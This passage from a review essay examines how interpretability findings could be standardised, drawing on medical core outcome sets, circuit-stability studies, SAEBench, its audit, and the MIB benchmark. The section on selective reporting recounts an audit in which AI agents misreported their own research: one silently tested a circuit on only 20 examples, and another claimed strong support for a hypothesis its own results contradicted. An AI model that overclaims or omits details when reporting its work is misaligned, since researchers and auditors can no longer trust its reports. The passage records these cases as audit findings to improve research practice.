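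Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times, search for the circuit each time, and report how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8, where 1 means identical circuits. In their own tests, the overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks.

### Whether fixing one choice is enough

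*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Pravin Mahale, comes closest to testing what standardisation would achieve. Mahale varied seven choices at once for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the part of the network where the behaviour mainly arises and how widely it is spread.

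Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers.

Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made one of the choices the same way. Fixing the evaluation metric helped most, but only reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing the kind of ablation reduced it to 70%. Much of the rest came from differences in circuit size. When he compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about where the behaviour arises. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the real circuits carry some information.

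These figures come from one small model and one task, and the exact percentages could easily change in another setting. More than half of the combinations yielded no circuit under the study's rules. Of the combinations that did, 52% used the same metric, compared with the 25% expected if all four metrics had been equally productive. Even with the limited setting, this pattern counts against a core set that standardised only a metric or only an ablation method. A core set would have to fix several choices together.

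Makou and colleagues are more optimistic about such disagreements. They conclude that circuits with different connections often carry out the same computation, which would make conflicting descriptions matter less. Their best evidence is that circuits found with one set of words usually work nearly as well on others. They also report that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. This is weaker support than it seems, because two unrelated circuits that were each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of examples by chance.

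After correcting for chance, Mahale found almost no agreement, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the words, while Mahale mainly varied the method. Circuits may be interchangeable only when researchers find them in the same way.

### The dispute over group operations

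The two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues describe studied small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third. For example, reshuffling five cards in one way and then in another always has the same effect as some third reshuffling. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks instead sort the elements into subsets called cosets and use those to work out the answer.

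Wu and colleagues (2025) later reconciled the two accounts, which had been impossible to compare because the teams used different methods. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for shared guidelines on auditing experiments, but it only partly supports that argument. Agreed tests might have shown sooner that both explanations were incomplete, but an explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still describe the mechanism in the wrong terms, or in only one of several useful ways. Nothing in Lan and colleagues' description suggests that either team hid an unwelcome result, and teams can contradict each other simply because they made different choices.

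### What is known about selective reporting

This shows that interpretability researchers have room to choose, but not that they choose the results that suit them. A paper that reports the 83% from the invented example could read the same in three different cases. Its author may have used mean ablation because an earlier paper did, and never tried anything else. She may have run both tests and preferred mean ablation for a reason she could defend. Or she may have run both and published the higher score.

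*ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates an argument from statistics, known as the garden of forking paths, that even a single analysis can mislead if the analyst chose it after seeing the data. Researchers make such a choice, perhaps without realising it, when they look at a few circuit outputs, notice that one kind of prompt works well and build the evaluation around it. Asking them how many tests they ran would not reveal this.

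Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed audit of interpretability research so far in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a project's report, runs its code, and tries to reproduce the results and extend them to new cases. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. Ten of the AI projects replicated known results, and the other ten investigated open questions.

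More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. These totals sound worse than they are, because the system ran three times and a project failed a check if it failed in any run. Some failures were also minor, such as a missing software package or repetitive code. Three authors also assessed the projects by hand, one person per project, and agreed with the system on more than 80% of the checks. The system found 67 of the 87 problems they found, and 51 they had missed.

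Several of the failures resemble selective reporting. In one project, an AI agent measured how well a circuit's outputs matched the model's on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set, so the partial data made the circuit look worse, and the omission looks more like carelessness than an attempt to flatter the result. Another agent, studying indirect object identification, overclaimed more clearly. It concluded that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit had retained -4.2% of the model's performance. One project written by people lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper. Missing code prevents anyone from checking a result, but it does not show whether the authors left out other results.

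When Bai and colleagues removed the system's access to the code, or its ability to run it, its agreement with the human assessors fell to about 45% on average. If reviewers checked a reporting format only against the text of a paper, they would probably miss many of the same problems.

The audit also compared each project's plan with what its code did, and 23.3% of projects failed that check. For the ten human projects, these failures can't be used to count outcome switching. Their repositories often had no separate plan, so Bai and colleagues reconstructed the goals and methods from the finished paper, and any outcome dropped before the write-up would be missing from the reconstructed plan too. The AI agents wrote their own plans, but their habits may not tell us much about how people report results.

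Experienced researchers list cherry-picking among the field's common faults, but there is no estimate of how often it happens. COMPare could count switched outcomes in trials because trials have plans dated before they begin. Few interpretability studies have such records, so nobody can make the same count for the field. Mahale's study is one of the few that do. He published his plan in advance, drafted an abstract for each possible direction of the result, and kept a dated list of every departure from the plan, noting whether he had already seen the affected result.

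## How a core set is agreed and what one for interpretability could contain

A core outcome set would take some of these choices away from individual researchers, but someone first has to decide which outcomes belong in it. Medical researchers have a fairly settled procedure for this, which Williamson and colleagues describe in their handbook for the COMET Initiative, an organisation that promotes core outcome sets and keeps a public database of them.

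### From the scope to a list of candidates

Developers first define the scope of the set, meaning the condition, patients and treatments it will cover. A prostate cancer set could cover all patients or only those whose cancer has not spread, and all treatments or only surgery. Williamson and colleagues call defining the scope one of the hardest steps. Of the 227 sets published by the end of 2014, 53% did not specify whether they applied to all treatments or to one kind.

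The next step is to check that nobody else has made or is making the same set. In 2014 a researcher in Watford, England, asked COMET to register a project on delirium, and in 2015 a researcher in Toronto made the same request. Neither knew about the other until COMET put them in touch, after which they worked on a single set.

Developers should then publish a protocol that fixes who will vote and how many votes an outcome needs. Otherwise, a team could count the votes and then choose a threshold that lets in its favourite outcomes. Clinical trials have protocols for the same reason.

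To list candidates, developers collect the outcomes that earlier studies measured and merge those that are essentially the same. A review of weight-loss surgery found 41 ways of assessing weight, which became one item in the survey. But earlier studies cover only what researchers thought worth measuring, so developers increasingly interview patients as well. Bakhbakhi, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, found 391 outcomes in 240 studies and another 298 in interviews with bereaved parents. They merged and tested these until 100 remained. Isolation, an outcome that came directly from the interviews, reached the final set.

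### The vote

Voting is usually a Delphi survey with two or three rounds. Voters score each outcome from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 means the outcome has limited importance, 4 to 6 means it is important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means it is critical. Before scoring again, voters see their own earlier scores alongside other people's.

*A protocol for developing, disseminating, and implementing a core outcome set (COS)*, a plan for research on pelvic floor injuries in childbirth, contains a typical voting rule. An outcome enters the set if, in each stakeholder group, over 70% of participants rate it critical and under 15% rate it unimportant. If the percentages are reversed, the participants have agreed to leave it out. Any other result counts as a lack of consensus, and the outcome is also left out. Williamson and colleagues explain that such rules are based on the idea that most people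 should want the outcome in the set and only a small minority should see little value in it. Developers rarely justify the exact percentages.

The voters normally include patients or carers, clinicians and researchers, and sometimes regulators or drug companies. Counting each group's votes separately keeps large groups from outvoting small ones. Kirkham, Gorst and colleagues (2016), in *Core Outcome Set–STAndards for Reporting*, used a similar survey, with two rounds, to write a reporting format for papers that develop core sets. Those who completed both rounds were 107 users of core sets, 40 journal editors, 25 developers and 11 patient representatives. An item needed 70% support in every group, so the 11 patient representatives could block consensus on it just as the 107 users could.

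A hypothetical vote on two interpretability outcomes by 80 researchers and 20 auditors shows how much this choice matters. Suppose hardly anyone rates either outcome unimportant, so only the 70% threshold affects the result.

| Invented example | Reconstruction accuracy | Usefulness to a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers rating it critical | 64 of 80 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Auditors rating it critical | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
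| Everyone together | 72% | 58% |
| Over 70% of all voters | In | Out |
| Over 70% in every group | Out | Out |
| Over 70% in at least one group | In | In |

With a single pool, the researchers decide both outcomes because there are four times as many of them. Requiring every group to agree produces a short set that may leave out what one group most needs, while requiring only one group to agree can make the set very long.

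Bakhbakhi and colleagues planned to use the last of these rules and ran into that problem, because more than 77 outcomes would have qualified. They raised the threshold from 70% to 75% and tightened the other condition, which still left 65 outcomes. They had said in their protocol that they might do this, but they did it after the second round, when they could already see the votes.

Interpretability researchers would probably have the same difficulty, since few would rate faithfulness or stability as unimportant. Voters who can give every outcome a 9 don't have to choose between them. Some developers of medical core outcome sets have instead given each voter 100 points to divide among the outcomes.

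Losing voters between rounds can also make the group seem more united than it was, if people who disagree with the majority are more likely to drop out. In the stillbirth survey, 40% of participants did not return for the second round. Their first-round scores were similar to those of people who stayed, except on two outcomes, and both of those reached the next stage anyway.

### The meeting and the choice of instruments

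After the survey, a smaller group meets to settle the list. Bakhbakhi and colleagues held four online meetings of 14 to 31 people. Only parents took part in the first, so that they could speak without feeling intimidated by professionals. An outcome needed 75% of the votes to be kept at this stage. The meetings reduced the 65 outcomes to eight for all studies of stillbirth care and 11 for particular kinds of study.

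Part of that reduction came from merging outcomes, so "Mental health and emotional wellbeing" now covers depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and more. Bakhbakhi and colleagues acknowledge that such definitions may be too vague for trials. Stigma had not reached consensus in the survey, but participants in the meetings brought it back, partly because a validated scale for it already existed. So existing instruments can influence which outcomes are chosen, even when developers mean to settle the outcomes first. In interpretability, this influence could favour the outcomes that are easiest to compute.

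Choosing instruments takes another four steps. Developers define exactly what they want to measure, search for existing instruments, assess how good and how practical each one is, and then agree on a recommendation. When rheumatologists did this for fatigue, they found 23 scales, of which only six had enough evidence of validity to pass most of their criteria. In 63% of the 227 published sets, developers recommended what to measure but not which instruments to use.

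Groups that follow the procedure carefully can still agree on different core sets. Two groups used different methods to choose outcomes for childhood asthma, and their lists overlapped but were not identical. The stillbirth set also reflects who voted, since about 96% of the parents lived in high-income countries. A separate set for low- and middle-income countries shares two of its outcomes and adds three others, including obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury.

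### Who would take the patients' place

Patients vote on the outcomes because they live with the results of treatment and notice things researchers overlook, as they did with fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis. Their involvement became common fairly recently. Only 19% of the sets published by the end of 2014 reported including patients, compared with 88% of those under development in April 2016.

No single group has the same position in interpretability. The groups that could fill it want different things from an explanation. This was clear at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where 20 researchers discussed how to evaluate explainable AI. That wider field also includes methods for explaining a model's output without looking inside it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise the seminar's conclusions in *Explainability in Focus*.

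Auditors check whether a system has a required property, such as fairness. They may work for an independent inspection body or a regulator, but a developer can also audit a system. According to Stumpf and colleagues, auditors need explanations that match how the system works, stay similar for similar inputs and cover as many cases as possible. Auditors also need to understand the explanations. How well a person performs a task with the system's help matters much less in an audit.

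Developers who want to repair a model care whether explanations help them do it. The right test compares how much they improve the model with explanations and without them. Users of a decision aid, such as nurses deciding who gets an intensive care bed, need to know when to follow its advice. In the seminar's example of an AI system that screens job applications, an applicant would want to know what she could change to get a different result.

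The applicant looks most like a patient because the decision affects her directly. But Stumpf and colleagues point out that people harmed by such systems often don't realise it, particularly in cases of discrimination. The applicant would also struggle to say whether researchers should replace a network's activity with averages or with activity from another prompt.

Because voters differ in expertise, some developers of medical core outcome sets let them mark an outcome as one they cannot score. Williamson and colleagues also suggest that specialists in research methods could help choose the instruments without voting on the outcomes. In interpretability, the people who rely on the results could similarly vote on what to measure, and researchers could then work out how to measure it.

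Auditors should probably have the role that patients have in medical core sets, because they must act on findings they often did not produce. Regulators have a similar interest but may have less experience of using the methods. Developers have that experience, but a company that wants to release a model benefits if the tests are easy to pass. Setting a separate voting threshold for each group would stop any of them from outvoting the others.

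Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage than in medicine. Williamson and colleagues advise developers to watch for voters who created one of the instruments being considered or whose work focuses on one outcome. Interpretability researchers have largely designed their own measures, so excluding everyone with such an interest would remove much of the field's expertise. These researchers could instead declare which methods and measures are theirs before voting.

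The Dagstuhl list for auditors contains one doubtful item, how much auditors say they trust the system. An auditor may trust a faulty system because its explanations are persuasive, so a high score could mean the audit has failed.

### The five dimensions proposed by Barez and colleagues

The nearest thing to a draft list comes from the survey by Barez and colleagues. They group 15 example measures under five dimensions.

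| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects of the components? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed? |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
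| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? |

In medical terms, the dimensions are outcome domains and the formulas are candidate instruments.

**Attribution faithfulness.** Intervening on every component of a large network is slow, so many methods estimate each component's importance instead. Researchers can check the estimates by calculating the correlation

$$\text{EffectAgreement} = \rho_{x \sim B}\big(a(S,x),\, s(S,x)\big)$$

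where $a(S,x)$ is the estimated importance of the components $S$ on prompt $x$, $s(S,x)$ is the effect measured by intervening on them, and $B$ is the behaviour under study. A method that exaggerated every effect threefold would still get a perfect correlation, so Barez and colleagues also suggest reporting the average size of the error. Their use of "faithfulness" is narrower than that of circuit researchers, whose faithfulness score is closer to the sufficiency score described below.

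**Completeness.** For SAEs and other methods that reconstruct a network's activity, one measure is loss recovery. The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Researchers replace the original activity with the SAE's reconstruction and calculate

$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model works as well with the reconstruction as with its own activity, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than ablation. Barez and colleagues allow researchers to ablate by inserting zeros, averages or random noise. If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 with the reconstruction, the score depends on how much the ablation raises the loss.

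| Loss after ablation | Calculation | Loss recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | (3.2 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) | 0.90 |
| 10.0 | (3.2 − 10.0) / (3.0 − 10.0) | 0.97 |
| 3.1 | (3.2 − 3.1) / (3.0 − 3.1) | −1 |

All three rows use the same SAE, which adds 0.2 to the loss each time. But a reader who saw only the first two scores would think that one SAE lost 10% of the model's performance and another only 3%. A researcher can therefore raise the score by choosing a more destructive ablation. In the last row, the ablation does so little damage that the denominator is close to zero.

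Barez and colleagues recognise that the score has no fixed limits and suggest developing a version that does. That would deal with the −1 but not necessarily with the gap between 0.90 and 0.97. A core set would need to specify which ablation to use. It could also require researchers to publish all three losses, which would take no extra work and would let readers see the 0.2.

**Stability.** A random seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training. To measure agreement across seeds, researchers run the method $K$ times and average the similarity of every pair of results:

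$$\text{Agreement across seeds} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} \text{sim}(F_i, F_j)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of features or circuits found in run $i$, sim is the similarity of two such sets, and the sum counts each pair once. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.4.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate the similarity. One option for SAEs is to pair the features from two runs in the way that maximizes the overall similarity within pairs. If three pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their average is 0.7, but if a pair counts as a match only above 0.8, the agreement is one in three. Both figures are reasonable summaries, and a core set would have to specify which one to report.

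A high stability score does not show that a finding is right, because a method that gave the same explanation for every network would be perfectly stable. Running the method on an untrained network would expose the problem, since the explanation would stay the same.

**Causal validity.** The necessity score is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate the components, and the sufficiency score is the share that remains when they ablate everything else:

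$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x))\big]} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x_{\bar{S} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_{\bar{S}}}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x))\big]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and $\bar{S}$ for everything outside $S$. The other symbols are the same as in the Eiffel Tower example. There, ablating an attention head cut the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" from 4 to 1, so the head's necessity was 0.75. With a backup head in place, the gap fell only to 3.5, so its necessity was about 0.13.

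The sufficiency formula does not subtract the gap that remains when the whole model is ablated. In the earlier example of a circuit tested with mean ablation, the gap was 4.0 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the fully ablated model. The circuit's sufficiency is 0.85, but an empty circuit would score 0.10. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to compare each result with the result for random components of the same size, which should show how much of the score does not depend on choosing the right components. They also note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, so a core set that required high scores on all three would rule out most circuits.

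Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on a group of behaviours $\mathcal{B}$, made up of the target and some controls:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B' \in \mathcal{B}} |s(S,B')|}$$

If ablating a component changes the target by 3 points and every control by 0.5, the specificity is 3/4, or 0.75, with two controls and 3/8, or about 0.38, with ten, although the component is equally specific in both cases. A researcher could therefore improve the score by testing fewer controls, so a core set would have to fix the list of controls to make scores comparable. Side effects can also cancel out, because each $s$ is an average over prompts. If the ablation raises a control measure by 2 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the formula counts no side effect.

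**Human interpretability.** Explanation utility measures how much an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs:

$$\text{Expl-Utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the utility is 0.15. If the task is easy and they are already right 95% of the time, even a perfect explanation cannot score above 0.05. The score also depends on the participants, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor.

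Barez and colleagues combine the five dimensions in a protocol:

1. Define the model, the layers and the behaviour, with tests and clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions in the network's activity or individual neurons.
3. Apply the method with different random seeds, settings and training details.
4. Evaluate the results on all five dimensions.
5. Report all five, including failures and behaviour that the method does not explain.

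Like a core outcome set, the last step stops researchers from leaving out a dimension that went badly. But they would still choose the measures within each dimension, and the protocol does not require a dated public record of that choice. A researcher could report stability across seeds, where her method does well, and omit stability across reworded prompts, where it doesn't.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some contexts better, that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and that a method's results can depend on the task. They also warn that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies, and that human studies are slow, expensive and subjective. Expense matters especially for a core set because every study has to measure everything in it. Their 15 measures are more like the long list that developers of medical core sets draw up before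 a vote than the short list they end with.

### What other lists include

Researchers in explainable AI had already drawn up longer lists. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 361 papers published at 12 leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new method, one in three supported it only with individual examples, and one in five tested it with users. The review also derived 12 properties from the literature on what makes a good explanation, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co". The table shows roughly how these properties and the Dagstuhl criteria correspond to the five dimensions.

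| Barez and colleagues | Co-12 | Dagstuhl seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correctness | Fidelity |
| Completeness | Completeness | Coverage |
| Stability | Consistency, continuity | Stability |
| Causal validity | Partly correctness | Partly fidelity |
| Human interpretability | Context, coherence, controllability | Understanding, trust, reliance |

The other Co-12 properties mostly concern the form of an explanation. They cover its size, its presentation, whether it uses concepts people understand, whether it includes a measure of confidence, and whether it shows why the model gave one answer instead of another.

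Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness, how truthfully an explanation describes the model, from coherence, how well it fits what people already believe. The distinction matters because a model trained on flawed data may reason badly. A correct description of that reasoning would look wrong, and users might prefer a false one that sounds sensible. A core set that measured only whether people found explanations reasonable would score the false description higher.

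Some desirable properties also conflict. A list of every calculation in a network would be complete, but nobody could read it. Researchers can still report both completeness and size if the core set requires them only to measure these properties, not to reach a certain score. Barez and colleagues go further, writing that strong methods should do well on all five dimensions.

The lists also use terms differently. For Stumpf and colleagues, stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity. For Barez and colleagues, stability covers reworded prompts as well as changes of random seed and settings. If a Delphi survey asked only about "stability", 90% of voters might call it critical while having different tests in mind.

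This problem is widespread. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications that proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of them overlapping or synonymous. Developers of medical core outcome sets address the problem by writing plain definitions and testing them before the vote. Bakhbakhi and colleagues, for example, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked through a draft of the survey. An interpretability survey would need the same preparation. Merging the existing properties might be more useful than proposing new ones.

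### Guidelines that stay open to revision

Lan and colleagues instead propose reaching agreement through an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms that would not fill a paper. Anyone could then propose a guideline on its own page, for example that every circuit study should run a certain test, and support it with evidence from the platform. Others might reply that a later study had found a flaw in the test. Professional auditors could consult these debates when choosing their own standards.

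The guidelines would set only minimum requirements and would never be final. Lan and colleagues want researchers to treat them as "guides, not doctrines" and to drop any that rest on personal preference. They also say nobody should trust the system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Participants at the meeting held by Kirkham and colleagues similarly warned that people may not use a reporting format if its first version is too strict.

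Lan and colleagues give four example guidelines for all methods. Researchers should test explanations on new kinds of data, evaluate random or complete samples instead of favourable examples, run null baselines, and support causal claims with interventions. Other guidelines apply to one kind of method. For example, SAE researchers should check how often a feature fails to respond to the concept it seems to represent. These guidelines describe how to do a study, but some imply an outcome that a core set could list, such as the result on an untrained network.

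An open debate can respond to new evidence much faster than a Delphi survey. The stillbirth meetings alone ran from January 2022 to May 2023, which is a long time in interpretability. But a vote has a definite end, and Lan and colleagues have no rule for deciding when a proposal has become a standard. They acknowledge they have not yet recruited active users or settled who would govern and enforce the guidelines. The loudest contributors could also dominate a forum, whereas separate voting groups protect people who are few in number or short of time.

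Frequent revision would also make studies harder to compare, because two papers could both follow the guideline on stability but use different versions of it. Numbered versions with fixed dates would help. The platform could supply evidence for each new vote.

The five dimensions and the platform are not independent signs of agreement in the field, because Michael Lan, Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers.

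### One set or several

The five dimensions are broad enough to cover every family of methods, but Barez and colleagues recommend different measurements for each.

| Method | Completeness | Stability | Causal validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Accuracy of the reconstruction, loss recovery | Same features across seeds | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity of features |
| Circuits | Share of the behaviour the circuit accounts for | Seeds, settings and reworded prompts | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and swapping activity between inputs |
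| Probes | Range of concepts and kinds of data | Seeds and samples of training data | Effect of changing the activity the probe relies on |
| Steering vectors | Range of relevant behaviours | Strength of steering, seeds and reworded prompts | Effect on the target and side effects |

A single set would therefore give all studies the same headings without making their numbers comparable. An SAE with a loss recovery of 0.90 and a circuit that affects the behaviour on 90% of prompts could both appear as 90% complete, but the two figures measure different things.

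Separate sets for SAEs, circuits, probes and steering vectors would fit each method better. Researchers could compare one SAE with another on identical measures, and those who work on the same method could probably agree on a set sooner because they already share much of their vocabulary. In medicine, 40% of the 227 published sets likewise covered only one kind of treatment. But separate sets would not let readers compare different methods, for example to see which steers a model best.

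A medical set usually starts from a condition, so a drug and an operation for the same disease can be judged by the same outcomes. An equivalent set for interpretability would start from what researchers want to do, such as steering a model, detecting a hidden behaviour or explaining how a model completes a task. Stumpf and colleagues similarly recommend choosing criteria for explainable AI according to how people will use the explanation.

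Bakhbakhi and colleagues realised that one list of outcomes would not suit every study. Whether doctors identified the cause of death is irrelevant to a trial of counselling, for example, so they applied that outcome only to studies of investigations after a stillbirth. Interpretability research could likewise have a very short list for all studies and a few more outcomes for each purpose. The shared list might contain only agreement between repeated runs and the result on a null baseline.

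For studies that aim to steer a model, a first draft for voters to consider could add three outcomes:

- the change in the target behaviour
- the change in a fixed group of other behaviours
- the share of prompts on which steering fails or has the opposite effect

Researchers could report these outcomes for any steering method, whether it uses an SAE feature, a circuit or a vector. An auditor would also learn more about the risks of steering from them than from reconstruction error. Voters could agree on them before anyone had decided which other behaviours to test or how to score a trait such as politeness, but the results would not be comparable until those choices were made. Some benchmarks already standardise such choices by giving every method the same tasks and scoring rules.

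## What shared benchmarks have made comparable

A benchmark is a fixed test that anyone can run on a new method. A core outcome set might require every SAE study to report how cleanly the features separate different concepts, and might name a formula. A benchmark also specifies the language model, the concepts to test and the software that computes the score. Two results on the same benchmark should therefore be easier to compare than two results that only follow the same core set.

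Benchmarks also lack a core set's agreement on what to measure and its expectation that researchers will report all of it. One team usually writes a benchmark, without a vote on what it should include. Nobody has to use it, and researchers who do can publish only some of the scores. Aaron Mueller and colleagues write in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, that any benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. Developers of a core set also make such a claim, but they have to persuade other people of it before the set exists.

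### SAEs on eight measures

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually report gains in reconstruction or sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains carry over to other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, using identical data in the same order. Their main results come from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

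They scored the SAEs on eight measures, which takes just under two hours per SAE on a single graphics card. One of the measures comes from *RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark by Huang and colleagues.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovery | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
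| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to classify texts, for example by profession or language |
| Absorption | Whether a feature for a general property, such as starting with S, misses words that narrower features have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
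| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting gender features helps a biased classifier to recognise professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession |

Fixing the instrument removes some of the freedom that researchers otherwise have. For loss recovery, for example, SAEBench always ablates by inserting zeros.

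Matryoshka SAEs would have looked like a step backwards in a paper that reported only reconstruction and sparsity. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that broad and narrow concepts can each keep a feature. They ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active, but did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two tests that delete features from a classifier's input.

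Larger dictionaries produced a similar conflict. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000, loss recovery and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who wants one feature per concept might therefore do better with a smaller dictionary, but they could not learn this from reconstruction scores alone. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several tasks.

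Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the eight scores into one, because users need different things and any weights would be arbitrary. Their choice of scores still reflects one team's priorities, and it has no measure of stability, one of the five dimensions that Barez and colleagues propose. The results also depend on the model. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

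### How small a difference SAEBench can detect

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the tests of general SAE quality in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to write. He first ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was very consistent. Its average score was 0.80, and a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be unlikely to arise by chance. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features had an average score of 0.094. On that test the difference would have to be 0.083 to be as unlikely, so scores of 0.06 and 0.13 could come from the same SAE.

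Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal had a worse fault. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both measures gave an SAE lower scores the longer it had trained. Karvonen and colleagues had focused on deleting 20 features, but even when Chanin deleted only ten, spurious correlation removal scores fell during training for two of four SAEs. He recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs. Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs were on these measures, so the case for that design is weaker than it first appeared. Matryoshka SAEs still have the best score on absorption, which Chanin did not audit because it diagnoses one specific failure.

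Most papers on SAEs compare small variations of a design, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, the kind of score that SAEBench was meant to supplement. On several of the other metrics, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended mostly on chance.

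The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.44 for four SAEs with very different designs and 0.08 for the four similar variants. SAEBench can therefore show broad differences between designs, but a researcher comparing close variants can probably find a metric that favours almost any of them.

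### Circuits and causal variables in MIB

MIB applies the same approach to circuits. It fixes the prompts and the replacement activity, which removes several of the choices that made earlier faithfulness scores hard to compare. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers can upload their circuits for scoring on hidden test data, so they cannot tune their methods to it.

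Faithfulness is scored at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's components, and summarised in two ways. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the network's connections, the summaries are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) means a circuit does the task better, while a lower circuit-model distance (CMD) means it behaves more like the full model. In the following invented example, with three circuit sizes weighted equally, the two measures give different winners.

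| Invented example | Small circuit | Medium circuit | Large circuit | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 180% | 120% | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| Method B | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Method A scores higher on CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. This makes it useful for finding the parts that help a model succeed, but Method B better describes what the model does.

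The same split appeared in a 2025 competition on MIB run by BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams and concludes that the best method for finding circuits depends on the metric. A combination of several existing methods did best on CPR, while a method that discards connections with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD.

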